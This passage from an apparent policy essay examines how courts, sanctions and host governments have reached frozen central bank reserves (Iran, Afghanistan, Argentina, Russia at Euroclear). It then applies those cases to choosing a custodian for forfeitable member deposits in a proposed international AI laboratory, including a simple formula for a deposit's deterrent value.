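The other explanation is that members would not punish one another. A minister who votes for a fine this year may need leniency next year, and the Commission needs the same governments for nearly everything else. The 2016 decision is hard to explain any other way. The Council found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action, so the threat had failed with both, but it fined neither.

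Ministers may simply have thought the fines were bad policy, as Moscovici's defenders could say, but a government deciding whether to comply would learn much the same lesson. Reluctance therefore seems to explain the cases that reached the last stage better than deterrence does, though deterrence may help explain why so few got that far.

Comparing governments that faced the deposits with governments that did not could provide better evidence. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2010)524* (2011) shows that the 2011 regulation applies only to states that use the euro, although the 3 percent limit applies to the others too. If the threat of a deposit worked, deficits after 2011 should have fallen more in the euro area than outside it, especially among governments that were close to having to lodge one. In November 2026, seven of the 21 euro-area governments were in an excessive deficit procedure,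 compared with three of the other six. This slightly favors deterrence, but six countries are far too few to tell whether the threat worked, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

Records of how ministers argued and voted would also help. If ministers whose own governments were over the limit pressed for leniency more often than the others, mutual protection would be the more likely explanation.

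The smaller fines offer another test of the two explanations. Cutting the fines should lead to more breaches if their size kept governments in line, or to more fines for the same breaches if their size kept the Commission and ministers from using them. The proposal against Bulgaria fits the second prediction, but Bulgaria is a small state and a new member of the euro. On the same day, the Commission took no further steps in eight other procedures, including those against France and Italy. It had grounds not to act against those two, since it had judged their draft budgets for 2027 compliant. Fining a country as large as France or Italy after it missed its targets would be much stronger evidence that members are willing to punish one another.

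## Whether courts, sanctions and host governments can reach the money

A decision about who should receive a deposit has no effect if someone else has already seized or frozen the money. Supporters of a neutral custodian count on treaties to prevent this. Those who would let one of the parties hold the deposit reply that a major financial power can reach the money almost anywhere, so moving it to a neutral country achieves little. Both sides can cite recent cases, because the danger depends on who wants the money. A depositor's private creditors need a court order. The custodian's host government can change the law that its courts apply. The government that issues the currency can give orders to banks that handle payments in it, and the custodian's shareholders can influence whom it serves.

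### Private creditors and Iran's bonds in New York

Courts usually bar even a creditor with a valid judgment against a state from seizing its central bank's reserves. A 2004 UN convention would make this a treaty rule, but it needs 30 parties to take effect and had 25 in early 2026, according to the Swiss law firm LALIVE's *Quick Answers on State Immunity* (2026). In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects property that a central bank holds "for its own account".

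Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi, lost that protection for about $1.75 billion of bonds. Its *Brief for Petitioner* (2015) argued that the bank held its interest in the bonds in Europe, as part of its currency reserves. Its own account was indeed in Europe, with Clearstream, a securities firm in Luxembourg, and in 2008 it had an Italian bank placed between itself and Clearstream. But Clearstream kept the bonds at Citibank in New York. Each firm in the chain had only a claim on the next one, and a New York judge could order Citibank, the last in the chain, to pay.

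The creditors were victims, and relatives of victims, of attacks that American courts had blamed on Iran, including the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut. In 2012 President Barack Obama froze Bank Markazi's American assets, and Congress passed a law directing that these bonds go to the victims, according to USIP's *Supreme Court Orders Iran to Compensate Terror Victims*. The law removed, for this one set of bonds, an immunity that an earlier act of Congress had created. Bank Markazi argued that Congress had in effect decided a pending case, which is a job for judges. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to two on 20 April 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bank Markazi v. Peterson*.

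Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The ICJ can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and Iran relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce to establish that consent. In 2019 the court held that the treaty did not cover claims based on a state's immunity, which removed Iran's most natural argument. The treaty did protect companies, so Iran had to argue that its central bank counted as a company.

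In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the ICJ held by ten votes to five that it had no jurisdiction over the claims about Bank Markazi, because the bank had bought the bonds as part of its work as a central bank, which is not the business of a company. Iran won compensation in principle for the United States' treatment of some other Iranian companies. But ASIL's *Shaping the Immunity of Central Banks* points out that the ICJ did not rule on the largest block of assets. A general commercial treaty was therefore poor protection for reserves. The Dutch notes of 1981 avoided this problem by naming the account and the banks they protected.

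A second case concerned money outside the United States. Clearstream owed Bank Markazi another $1.68 billion in bond proceeds, which it recorded on its books in Luxembourg. In 2017 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, concluded that an American court might order the money to New York, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Central Bank Asks Supreme Court to Consider Whether the Bank's Assets* (2018). The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the Second Circuit decided it again in *Peterson v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020). The 2017 ruling was therefore not final, but it suggests that a New York judge may be able to give any custodian that does business there orders about money it keeps elsewhere.

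### The claims on Afghanistan's reserves

Claimants have so far failed to get the $3.5 billion of Afghan reserves that stayed at the New York Fed when the United States moved the other half to the Fund for the Afghan People. Some are victims of the September 11 attacks who have won judgments against the Taliban. Others are victims of the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, who wanted the court to hold the money until they won judgments too.

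In *Havlish v. Taliban* (2025), decided on 26 August, a divided Second Circuit panel ruled against both groups. Reuters' *September 11, embassy bombing victims cannot seize Afghan bank assets* (2025) reports that the panel held that the 1976 act protected Afghanistan's central bank. In March 2026 the full appeals court refused the victims' request to rehear the case, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026). At least five judges dissented. One of them, Richard Sullivan, objected that the panel had treated the reserves as belonging to the "notional State of pre-Taliban Afghanistan" while the Taliban controlled the bank. The victims seem to have gone to the Supreme Court, since a filing there in June 2026 included the March order.

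The Afghan and Iranian reserves were both in New York, and the same statute covered both. The clearest difference is that Congress passed a law giving the Iranian bonds to creditors but has passed no such law for the Afghan reserves. The Afghan ruling also depends partly on the president's power to decide which foreign governments to recognize. A depositor in New York is therefore fairly safe from private creditors unless Congress or the president sides with them.

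Nor did the ruling return anything to Afghanistan. It kept the creditors out, but the American freeze stayed in place.

### Argentina's reserves in Basel

The BIS gave Argentina stronger protection from its creditors. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, two Cayman Islands investment funds, NML Capital and EM Limited, won judgments against it in New York. In November 2009 a judge in Basel attached Argentine money at the BIS for the funds' claims of about 1.03 billion Swiss francs. A cantonal authority declared the attachment orders void, and the funds appealed.

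In *136 III 379* (2010), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected an attempt to attach deposits at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The court relied on a 1987 agreement between Switzerland and the BIS, under which nobody may seize, attach or block deposits at the bank without its express prior consent. The BIS had refused consent.

The funds' best argument was that Argentina had abused the BIS's immunity by sending billions to Basel, through a central bank its government controlled, to hide the money from its creditors. They also argued that the BIS needed immunity only for its own work, and that attaching one customer's money would hardly disturb that work.

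The court replied that holding reserves for central banks was a core part of the BIS's work, so blocking deposits worth billions would seriously interfere with it. On the charge of abuse, the court reasoned that the BIS would no longer be independent of its host country if national judges could rule on which deposits were proper. The 1987 agreement leaves such questions to the BIS and the Swiss government, which must negotiate and can go to arbitration if they disagree.

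This left no court to hear the funds' complaint, which they argued violated their right of access to a court under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the right applied but found the restriction proportionate, because international organizations could not work properly if each host country's courts supervised them. The funds could still ask the Swiss government to take up the matter with the BIS. This apparently failed too, since Burgueño (2012) reported that the Swiss cabinet had backed Argentina's position.

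This is hard on creditors with valid judgments, but it is what a depositor would want, because the court never asked why Argentina had put the money there. American law does require courts to ask that kind of question. In a case that the same two funds brought over Argentine money at the New York Fed, the Second Circuit (2011) had to decide what it means for a central bank to hold property for its own account. Argentina won that case too, because its central bank was using the money for normal central banking. A forfeitable deposit might fail that test, since its purpose is to guarantee a promise.

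The BIS can waive the protection in Basel. A depositor could close this gap by having the BIS promise in the deposit agreement never to consent to an attachment.

### The Russian reserves at Euroclear

Private creditors are easier to guard against than governments, because a host government has no particular reason to help them. Russia's reserves in Belgium are the largest recent case of governments wanting the money themselves. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about €260 billion of its central bank's assets, according to Meduza (2026). Most of this was at Euroclear in Brussels.

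Euroclear's holdings have become mostly cash as Russia's bonds have matured. At the end of June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of its bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The €202 billion includes some assets of other Russian owners.

European governments have taken income from the frozen Russian assets but have not spent the principal. By the end of March 2026, Euroclear had paid out €6.6 billion of earnings on the assets to support Ukraine, according to Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark*. Belgium also taxes the earnings Euroclear keeps. The European Union's legal position is that the cash accumulating at Euroclear does not belong to Russia's central bank, which has only a claim on Euroclear for it. When the host government decides who gets the income,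 a depositor can expect a less even-handed decision than the Tribunal's on the Security Account's interest.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed using the principal as well, through what it called a reparations loan. Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* describes how it would have worked:

1. The EU would borrow the cash from Euroclear and give it EU debt in return.
2. The EU would lend the cash to Ukraine.
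3. Ukraine would repay the EU only if Russia paid reparations, and the EU would then repay Euroclear.

Under the plan, Russia would have kept its claim on Euroclear, so supporters could say that nobody had confiscated anything. They also liked that it spared their own taxpayers, at least at first. But if the sanctions had ended without reparations, Russia could have demanded about €200 billion from Euroclear, which would have held EU debt instead of cash, while the EU waited for money from Ukraine that was never likely to come.

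Belgium feared that it would have to pay. The frozen money at Euroclear equaled almost a third of the country's annual output, according to Newsday. *'Fundamentally wrong': Belgian prime minister doubles down on opposition to reparations loan* (Liboreiro, 2025) described a letter in which Prime Minister Bart De Wever demanded that other governments guarantee the whole sum, jointly and without conditions, along with arbitration costs and other losses. He also wanted cover for Euroclear's holdings in countries friendly to Russia, where Moscow might retaliate. He warned that other states would see the loan as confiscation and "may fundamentally question their willingness to hold assets in Europe".

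Some of these fears were probably exaggerated. The Centre for European Reform's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan* argued that contracts, regulation and law would all keep Euroclear from defaulting. But De Wever compared the danger to a plane crash, which is rare but terrible. Even a small risk gave him reason to object, because the other governments were asking Belgium to bear it.

Belgium could not formally veto the loan, because the others could have adopted it by majority vote. Instead, on the night of 18 December 2025, they agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion that the EU would borrow on the markets, and reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay it.

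### The freeze without an end date

A few days before that summit, the governments had made the freeze much harder to end. Under the earlier sanctions, all 27 had to renew it every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by voting no. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) replaced this with an open-ended ban on transfers. A majority adopted the ban under an economic emergency power, and it lapses only after Russia ends the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy.

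The regulation also bars enforcement in the EU of any ruling or arbitral award that Russia obtains over the ban. An arbitration clause in a depositor's contract would therefore be useless within the EU.

*From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the EU exceeded its powers because the freeze is really foreign policy, which normally requires unanimity. Russia's central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation. If it succeeds, the freeze might again depend on unanimous renewals.

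Russia has also pursued the custodian, Euroclear, in court. On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ordered it to pay the central bank 18.17 trillion rubles, about €200 billion, Meduza reported. Euroclear said the ruling did not affect its finances, then sued in Belgium to block it, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). In July the EU adopted another regulation. The Russian central bank says this regulation restricts its efforts to enforce the Moscow ruling in other countries as well, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

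The central bank's lawyers allege that the EU wrote the July text to help Euroclear in the Belgian case. They have asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters to get documents, and the court will hear arguments in February and March 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). Whether or not the allegation is true, an owner suing in the host's courts faces opponents who can change the rules during the case.

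By late 2026 the governments were still arguing about the principal of the Russian assets. Four of them renewed the push to use it in August, and in September Belgium told Ukraine to look to a new European loan instead. *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) reported that the €45 billion loan stalled at a summit on 27 November. Twenty-four of the 27 governments supported it, but the guarantee behind it needed all of them. Each failure to find other money makes the Russian assets more tempting to use. The leaders planned to return to the loan in mid-December.

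### Why dollars depend on American banks

A deposit can also be exposed to a government that has no authority over the custodian. Suppose a bank in Amsterdam holds $1 billion for a depositor and wants to pay it to a bank in Tokyo. The Amsterdam bank holds its dollars as a balance at a correspondent bank in New York, and the Tokyo bank has a New York correspondent too. To make the payment, the Amsterdam bank tells its correspondent to debit its account and pay the Tokyo bank's correspondent. The two New York banks then settle through the Federal Reserve or a private clearing house.

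Both correspondents must obey American law, so they have to stop the payment if the Treasury has frozen the depositor's property. The entry in Amsterdam still exists, and Dutch law may protect it, but the depositor cannot spend it. A foreign bank that tries to get around the freeze risks losing its own correspondent accounts, which is why the two South Korean banks did not release Iran's oil money.

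Central banks can avoid sending dollars through New York banks by paying each other on the books of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). But the recipient then holds its dollars at the BIS, and will need an American bank to spend them elsewhere.

Euros likewise depend on banks under European law. The 2022 sanctions cut Russia's central bank off from American and European banks, so it could no longer sell its reserves for dollars or euros, according to RegTech Africa. Dividing a deposit among several currencies keeps any single government from freezing all of it. That would have helped Russia only a little, because the governments that issue the dollar, the euro, the pound and the yen acted together.

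The Security Account has stayed in dollars for 45 years, through repeated rounds of American sanctions on Iran, probably because its payments went to Americans. A dollar deposit is safest when the United States wants it paid out, so it would be poor protection against a breach by the United States.

The choice of currency also affects how much a deposit is worth. If a state posts $1 billion in its own currency and that currency loses a fifth of its value, the state has only $800 million left to lose. Its government could cause such a fall by printing money. The agreement could require the state to make up the difference, but then the other members would depend on it to make new payments, as Americans depended on Iran. A currency that none of the members issues would avoid this, though few such currencies have markets large enough to absorb several billion dollars easily.

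### What the custodian's shareholders can do

The BIS suspended Russia's central bank on 10 March 2022, about two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. A BIS spokesperson said the central bank had lost access to "all BIS services, meetings and other BIS activities", according to Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The BIS said it was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would not help anyone evade them. The National Bank of Ukraine had asked for the suspension, according to its *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services*.

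Russia's central bank was a shareholder of the BIS, but this did not protect it. Many of the other shareholders were central banks of countries that had imposed sanctions, but the BIS gave the sanctions themselves as its reason and did not mention a shareholder vote. It also had a practical motive, since it could hardly manage other clients' dollar and euro reserves while defying the governments that issue those currencies.

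The immunity that defeated Argentina's creditors did not help Russia, because it keeps outsiders from seizing or blocking deposits but does not oblige the BIS to serve a customer. Russia may have a claim in contract, since the 1987 Swiss agreement allows the bank's customers to sue it over banking transactions unless they have agreed to arbitrate. Russia would have to persuade a judge or arbitrator that sanctions did not excuse the BIS from performing the contract.

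Shareholders can also protect a deposit if they would have to pay for its loss. In November 2026 Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, told the newspaper Le Soir that no amount of capital would let the company survive a unilateral confiscation of the Russian assets. She said its shareholders, who include the Belgian state, would have to help first, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). She was defending her company's interests, but more than four fifths of Euroclear's balance sheet was tied to one group of frozen assets, so it could not absorb a large loss by itself. Belgium therefore had a direct financial reason to oppose the reparations loan, in addition to its fears as the host country.

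### When the host itself wants the money

| Money | Who tried to reach it | Main obstacle | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian bonds at Citibank, New York | Private creditors, with help from Congress | US immunity statute | Creditors won |
| Afghan reserves at the New York Fed | Private creditors | US immunity statute | No payment to creditors, but still frozen |
| Argentine reserves at the BIS | Private creditors | Swiss agreement with the BIS | Creditors lost |
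| Russian reserves at Euroclear | EU governments | Belgium's fear of having to repay | Principal frozen but unspent, income going to Ukraine |
| Russia's access to the BIS | The BIS, following sanctions | None that worked | Suspended in 2022 |

Legal immunity has protected the money from private creditors, except where a legislature helped them, but it has not stopped governments from freezing it. The best protection against confiscation so far has been that it would hurt someone powerful.

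A treaty immunity depends on the host country's own courts and officials to enforce it. In Basel, a judge had attached Argentina's money before the BIS objected, the Swiss foreign ministry supported the BIS, and higher authorities reversed the order. The immunity held because Switzerland wanted to keep its promise. No government in the table tried to take money that it had specifically promised by treaty to leave alone, so these cases cannot show whether a government would keep such a promise if it had a strong reason to take the money.

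If a host country broke its promise, its legislature could order its courts to ignore the treaty. The depositor would still have a claim under international law, but it would need a tribunal with the power to hear it, and Iran had no such tribunal for its bonds. Only Switzerland and the BIS can invoke the arbitration clause in the Swiss agreement, so a depositor in Basel would have to rely on the BIS to do so.

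A treaty can still make it more expensive for a host government to take the money. One of De Wever's fears was that Russia would sue Belgium under an investment treaty and win the assets back. Russia could try to enforce such an award in other countries' courts, whatever the EU told its own judges to do. A treaty that let depositors take the host directly to arbitration and recover the full sum in compensation would give any host the same reason for caution.

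Even a strong treaty might not stop a freeze, because the host can argue that it has not taken the money. The EU describes its measures as temporary and reversible, and insists that Russia still owns its claim. A freeze delays repayment to an owner and may deprive it of interest, but it would do more damage to a forfeitable deposit. If a tribunal awarded a departing member's $1 billion to the remaining states and the host then froze the account, those states would get no compensation until the host lifted the freeze.

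## Who could hold deposits for an international AI laboratory

Several researchers have proposed that governments jointly own a laboratory that builds the most capable AI models. The laboratory could require a deposit from every member, and a state that withdrew or broke the rules by secretly training a rival model would forfeit its deposit to the others. Every member would then be both a depositor and a possible claimant, whereas only Iran posted money in 1981. One of the members might be the United States, which can freeze dollars almost anywhere.

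A deposit makes more sense for AI than for most joint research. A state that leaves CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, cannot take the accelerator with it. But an AI model is only code, and *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that anyone can copy it endlessly at no cost. A member could therefore wait for a breakthrough, copy the model and leave.

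### Funding, exit and penalties in the published proposals

The most concrete plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan's draft treaty is based on Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organization. Nine founding members would buy shares, and voting power would depend on shareholdings. The draft has no clause on withdrawal. Its main protections against a takeover by the United States are technical. Leaders of all the founding members could use kill switches in the data centers, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model.

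The voting rule would make any forfeiture difficult. Enforcing the treaty would take two thirds of the votes, and the United States would own 52 percent of the shares, so it could block any ruling against itself. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other eight founders would have 67 percent between them, so any one of them could defeat a ruling against itself unless smaller shareholders voted for the ruling.

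*Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European laboratory with a few outside partners. About €25 billion of the laboratory's initial budget would go to data centers. CFG wants governments and companies to make secure commitments at the start, and it wants clear rules for disciplining members that pass on technology without permission or deliberately obstruct the work.

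*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that cannot afford to compete alone. Goldstein and Salib instead propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one.

| Proposal | Members | Funding | Withdrawal | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | United States and eight allies, with others invited | Members buy shares | No rule | Exclusion from AI trade for countries not in good standing |
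| CFG | EU states, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Cites CERN's minimum commitment of seven years | Loss of votes, then of access, then expulsion |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, without the United States or China | Money and contributions in kind | No rule | None |
| Goldstein and Salib | United States and China | Both governments' AI investment | No rule | None |

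None of the four plans asks members for a forfeitable deposit or names a custodian.

CFG's penalties would work best against a member that wanted to stay. The same is true of the penalties in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), which reviews the budgets of 20 international organizations. It suggests that a member that does not pay its dues could lose its vote or its access to computing power. A state that has decided to leave has already given up its vote and may have its own computers.

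Exclusion from trade is a stronger threat because it continues after a state leaves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, argues that it could give other states a powerful incentive to sign if countries like the United States and China adopted it. It would be much harder to use against the United States, which Abecassis and colleagues estimate controls about three quarters of the world's AI computing power.

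*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) discusses treaties whose members cannot shut down one another's AI. Finke expects members to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. A deposit would also give them a financial reason to comply.

A few writers have considered similar arrangements outside the laboratory proposals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists escrow among the more speculative ways the United States could commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) examines whether two hostile states could secure a non-aggression pact with money in a smart contract, a program that runs on the kind of shared ledger used for cryptocurrencies. Lehmann finds that the states would have to pay in beforehand and would still need a trusted third party to rule on violations. The program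 would then be little more than an escrow account in a volatile currency, although it would keep the money outside any country's jurisdiction.

The closest thing to a deposit in an AI treaty is hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large clusters of AI chips or permanently disable them. The commentary also suggests moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

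No published source seems to compare custodians for a laboratory's deposits. Any ranking is therefore an inference from how they have treated other money.

### Four possible custodians

An international AI laboratory would probably need a body like the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, with neutral arbitrators holding the deciding votes, so that the custodian does not have to judge the conduct of the laboratory's members.

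Such a tribunal would work faster if the treaty listed breaches that are easy to verify. The superintelligence draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. It is far easier to establish whether inspectors got in than whether a member shared its research in good faith. The EU likewise found it easier to fine Spain for misreported statistics than for weak budget policy. Forethought's draft also sets a numerical limit on the computing power that members may use to train models without approval. But Finke notes that better data and algorithms would let models improve even under such a limit.

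| Custodian | Would it accept? | Whose pressure could it resist? | Whose order would it obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose bank under a neutral central bank | Probably, for a fee and an indemnity | Private creditors, but not the government that issues the currency | An escrow agent's, after a tribunal's ruling |
| BIS | Perhaps, if members' central banks asked | Private creditors, but not broad Western sanctions | That of whoever the deposit agreement named |
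| World Bank | Perhaps, under a rewritten contract | Creditors and most single members, but doubtfully the United States | The fund's governing body's |
| Member or host state | Almost certainly | Outsiders, but not its own government | Its own government's |

### A laboratory led by the United States

The Dutch arrangement of 1981 would be hard to repeat exactly, because the Netherlands would be a founding member of Forethought's American-led laboratory. Switzerland would be a suitable custodian for that laboratory, but CFG wants it as a founding member of the European one. Countries that are good at AI, or at making the machines for it, will tend to be members, so each laboratory would have to look for a neutral custodian among the countries left out.

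A Swiss version of the Settlement Bank would probably agree to hold the deposits on the terms the Dutch obtained. The main danger would come from the United States, the member with the most power to stop a payment. The other members would therefore want the United States to promise by treaty not to freeze the account, a promise missing from the Dutch notes of 1981. They would also want to keep most of the money in currencies other than the dollar, in case the United States broke that promise.

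The BIS is a good alternative. The members would not have to create a new bank, and the BIS already has the Swiss immunity that defeated Argentina's creditors. The Lockerbie escrow suggests that it would consider an unusual deposit. Its drawback is that it has other clients to protect, as Russia's suspension in 2022 suggests. A bank with a single account would have less to lose by carrying out an unpopular ruling, although its parent central bank could still come under pressure.

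The World Bank would be better suited to managing money for a laboratory's running costs than to holding its members' deposits. Its published accounts and standard contract would help members that were pooling money to spend. But for deposits, the members would have to rewrite that contract so that no member could withdraw its money and then break the agreement. The other members would also have to trust the Bank to pay them billions of dollars of American money even if the United States, its largest shareholder, objected.

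Deposits held by the United States would bind only the other members. Leaving the money there would still be simplest, because Forethought's proposal already puts half the data centers in the country, and Venezuela's oil account shows that the Treasury can return money quickly when the two governments agree.

A smaller state that hosted the laboratory might be more careful with the money. Belgium resisted spending Russia's frozen assets because it feared having to repay them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes developing AGI in companies with shareholders from many countries, and aims to reduce the risk of expropriation. Foreign shareholders could make a host similarly cautious, since seizing their property would hurt its standing with investors. But if the host were a member, it would be holding its own deposit.

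The special-purpose bank seems the best choice for this laboratory. Its governing treaty could address an American freeze directly, whereas the immunities of the BIS and the World Bank were written for other purposes.

### A laboratory that includes China

A joint laboratory with China is a distant prospect. Before President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, experts thought a sweeping deal on AI unlikely, according to *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026). The two leaders did agree on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), which is useful but far short of sharing the two countries' best models.

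If the United States and China built a laboratory together, neither would leave its deposit with the other or with the other's ally. China would also have good reason to refuse the World Bank, because the Bank opened the Ukraine fund even though Russia, a member like China, objected.

The BIS has a better claim to neutrality, because the central banks of both countries own shares in it. But if the United States and Europe imposed sanctions on China during a crisis, China would have to expect the BIS to suspend its central bank, as it did Russia's. The BIS might hesitate to suspend so large a shareholder and client, but China could hardly rely on that. A Swiss special-purpose bank would not remove the risk, since Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022.

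The United States and China could combine these options by setting up a Swiss foundation with an account at the BIS, as the United States did for the Afghan reserves. The Afghan fund's board must decide unanimously, and under that rule the American or Chinese trustee could veto any payment. The new foundation's statutes would instead have to require the trustees to carry out the tribunal's rulings.

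The choice of assets might matter more than the choice of bank. If the United States and China both posted dollars, the United States could block payment of its own deposit to China. Both could instead post gold or a currency that neither issues, such as Swiss francs. A custodian can transfer gold by changing the owner's name in its books, without a correspondent bank in New York. Gold pays no interest and its price swings widely, so the members would need to post more of it.

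If a laboratory had only two members and each received the other's forfeited deposit, both would have a financial reason to make weak accusations. The treaty could instead require the money to go to a purpose both had approved in advance, such as AI safety research. That would remove the incentive, but the injured member would receive no compensation from the deposit.

### What a deposit is worth as a deterrent

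A deposit deters a member only to the extent that the member expects to lose it. A rough estimate of that expected loss, in today's money, is:

E = B × r × h / (1 + i)^t

- B is the balance held when the member leaves.
- r is the chance that the tribunal orders forfeiture.
- h is the chance that the custodian then pays.
- i is the annual interest rate.
- t is the delay in years between the exit and the payment.

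Suppose a member has $10 billion on deposit. It estimates an 80 percent chance of a forfeiture ruling and a 90 percent chance that the custodian would carry it out, so its expected loss is $7.2 billion. If payment takes three years and the interest rate is 5 percent, the present value of that loss is $7.2 billion / 1.05³, or about $6.2 billion.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a record from which to estimate r or h, because no state appears to have lost such a deposit. The formula is still useful for comparing ways in which a deposit could fail:

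| Case, at 5 percent interest | B | r | h | t | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $10 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3 years | $6.2 billion |
| Member fails to refill half the deposit | $5 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3 years | $3.1 billion |
| Payment takes eight years | $10 billion | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8 years | $4.9 billion |
| Issuer of the currency will probably block payment | $10 billion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3 years | $2.1 billion |
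| Member can veto the ruling | $10 billion | 0 | 0.9 | 3 years | $0 |

Iran's failure to refill the Security Account would have halved the deterrent effect of a deposit of this kind, because it would have halved the balance. Delay does less damage. A wait of eight years, the time from Iran's breach to the ruling in Case A28, would reduce the deterrent effect by only about a fifth compared with a wait of three years. A veto is far worse than either, and Forethought's voting rule would give the United States one, so an American deposit of any size would have no deterrent effect.

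The estimate can also differ between members that post the same sum. If all the deposits were in dollars, the starting example might describe Canada fairly well, while the United States, which issues the dollar, would be closer to the case in which the issuer blocks payment. The deposit would then bind Canada about three times as strongly as the United States.

For simplicity, the formula keeps the amount at stake fixed at $10 billion. If the account earned interest and the departing member lost that too, delay would not weaken the deterrent, and E would be $7.2 billion. The formula also counts a payment that the custodian fails to make as no loss to the departing member. But if a host government froze the deposit, that member would lose the use of the money even though the others received nothing.

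### Clauses that the record suggests

Most of the failures since 1981 came from gaps in an agreement or from payments that a government could postpone. A laboratory's members could avoid many of them with the following rules:

- Each member pays its whole deposit before it gets access to the laboratory's models. Iran and France both offered to pay later, when the money was needed, and a promise of that kind is weakest just when a member wants to leave.
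- Every decision has a deadline, and a deadlock goes to arbitration. The Afghan fund has no deadline at all, while the one for the Lockerbie money returned part of it to Libya before the last condition was met.
- Interest stays in the account, and the treaty names who receives it and any surplus. The Algiers Accords left gaps on both points, which Iran and the United States had to take to the Tribunal.
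- All members indemnify the custodian jointly and severally, as the Tribunal required for the Dutch banks, so that it can recover a whole loss from whichever member is able to pay.
- The host and every member promise not to attach, freeze or confiscate the money. Depositors can take a host that breaks this promise to arbitration themselves, which the Swiss agreement with the BIS does not allow.
- The deposits are in several currencies or in gold, and no member posts its own currency. The mix should include issuers that are unlikely to act together, because Russia's dollars, euros, pounds and yen all became unusable at once.
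- Every member has the same duties to pay, refill and obey the tribunal, including the host and the largest shareholder. Iran resented posting security alone. No member votes on its own case.

Members could have equal duties but post deposits in proportion to their shares, since $10 billion would be trivial for the United States and enormous for New Zealand. Some members may still struggle to pay. In 2011, during Greece's debt crisis, CERN temporarily suspended the country's fees so that Greece could keep funding its own research institutes, according to Curl. A laboratory could be similarly flexible about annual dues, but for the deposit, it would be safer to let a poor member post less from the start than to let it pay late.

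The members would also have to decide what an orderly departure should cost. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom, and he recommends a right to withdraw on four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about four months. The superintelligence draft requires a year's notice.

States would be less likely to give proper notice before leaving if they lost their whole deposit anyway. Under the treaty, a state could forfeit all of its deposit if it stopped cooperating, but only a fifth, say, if it gave a year's notice and let inspectors verify its exit. The rest would have to stay locked until the inspectors had finished.

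### Whether any sum would be large enough

The best objection to the whole idea is that a state that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals would not stay in a laboratory for the sake of $6.2 billion. Patell and Guest give two versions of this objection. The first is that if powerful AI makes an economy grow enormously, sums that look very large today may come to seem trivial. The second is that, to reassure rivals, a commitment must cost more to break than even an aggressive government would expect to gain.

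Under this formula, the required deposit grows quickly. Suppose a member values a decisive advantage at $1 trillion. An expected loss of $6.2 billion would deter it from leaving only if doing so raised its chance of that advantage by less than about 0.6 percentage points. If leaving raised the chance by 10 points, the deposit would have to be about $160 billion, several times what CFG wants to spend on its whole laboratory in three years.

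A fixed deposit also shrinks each year relative to the cost of frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, slightly more than the deterrent in the example. At their growth rate, the figure would be about $38 billion in 2030. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. These estimates differ too much to be a good basis for setting a deposit that must last ten years.

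Even severe penalties sometimes fail. The superintelligence draft's commentary cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite UN sanctions.

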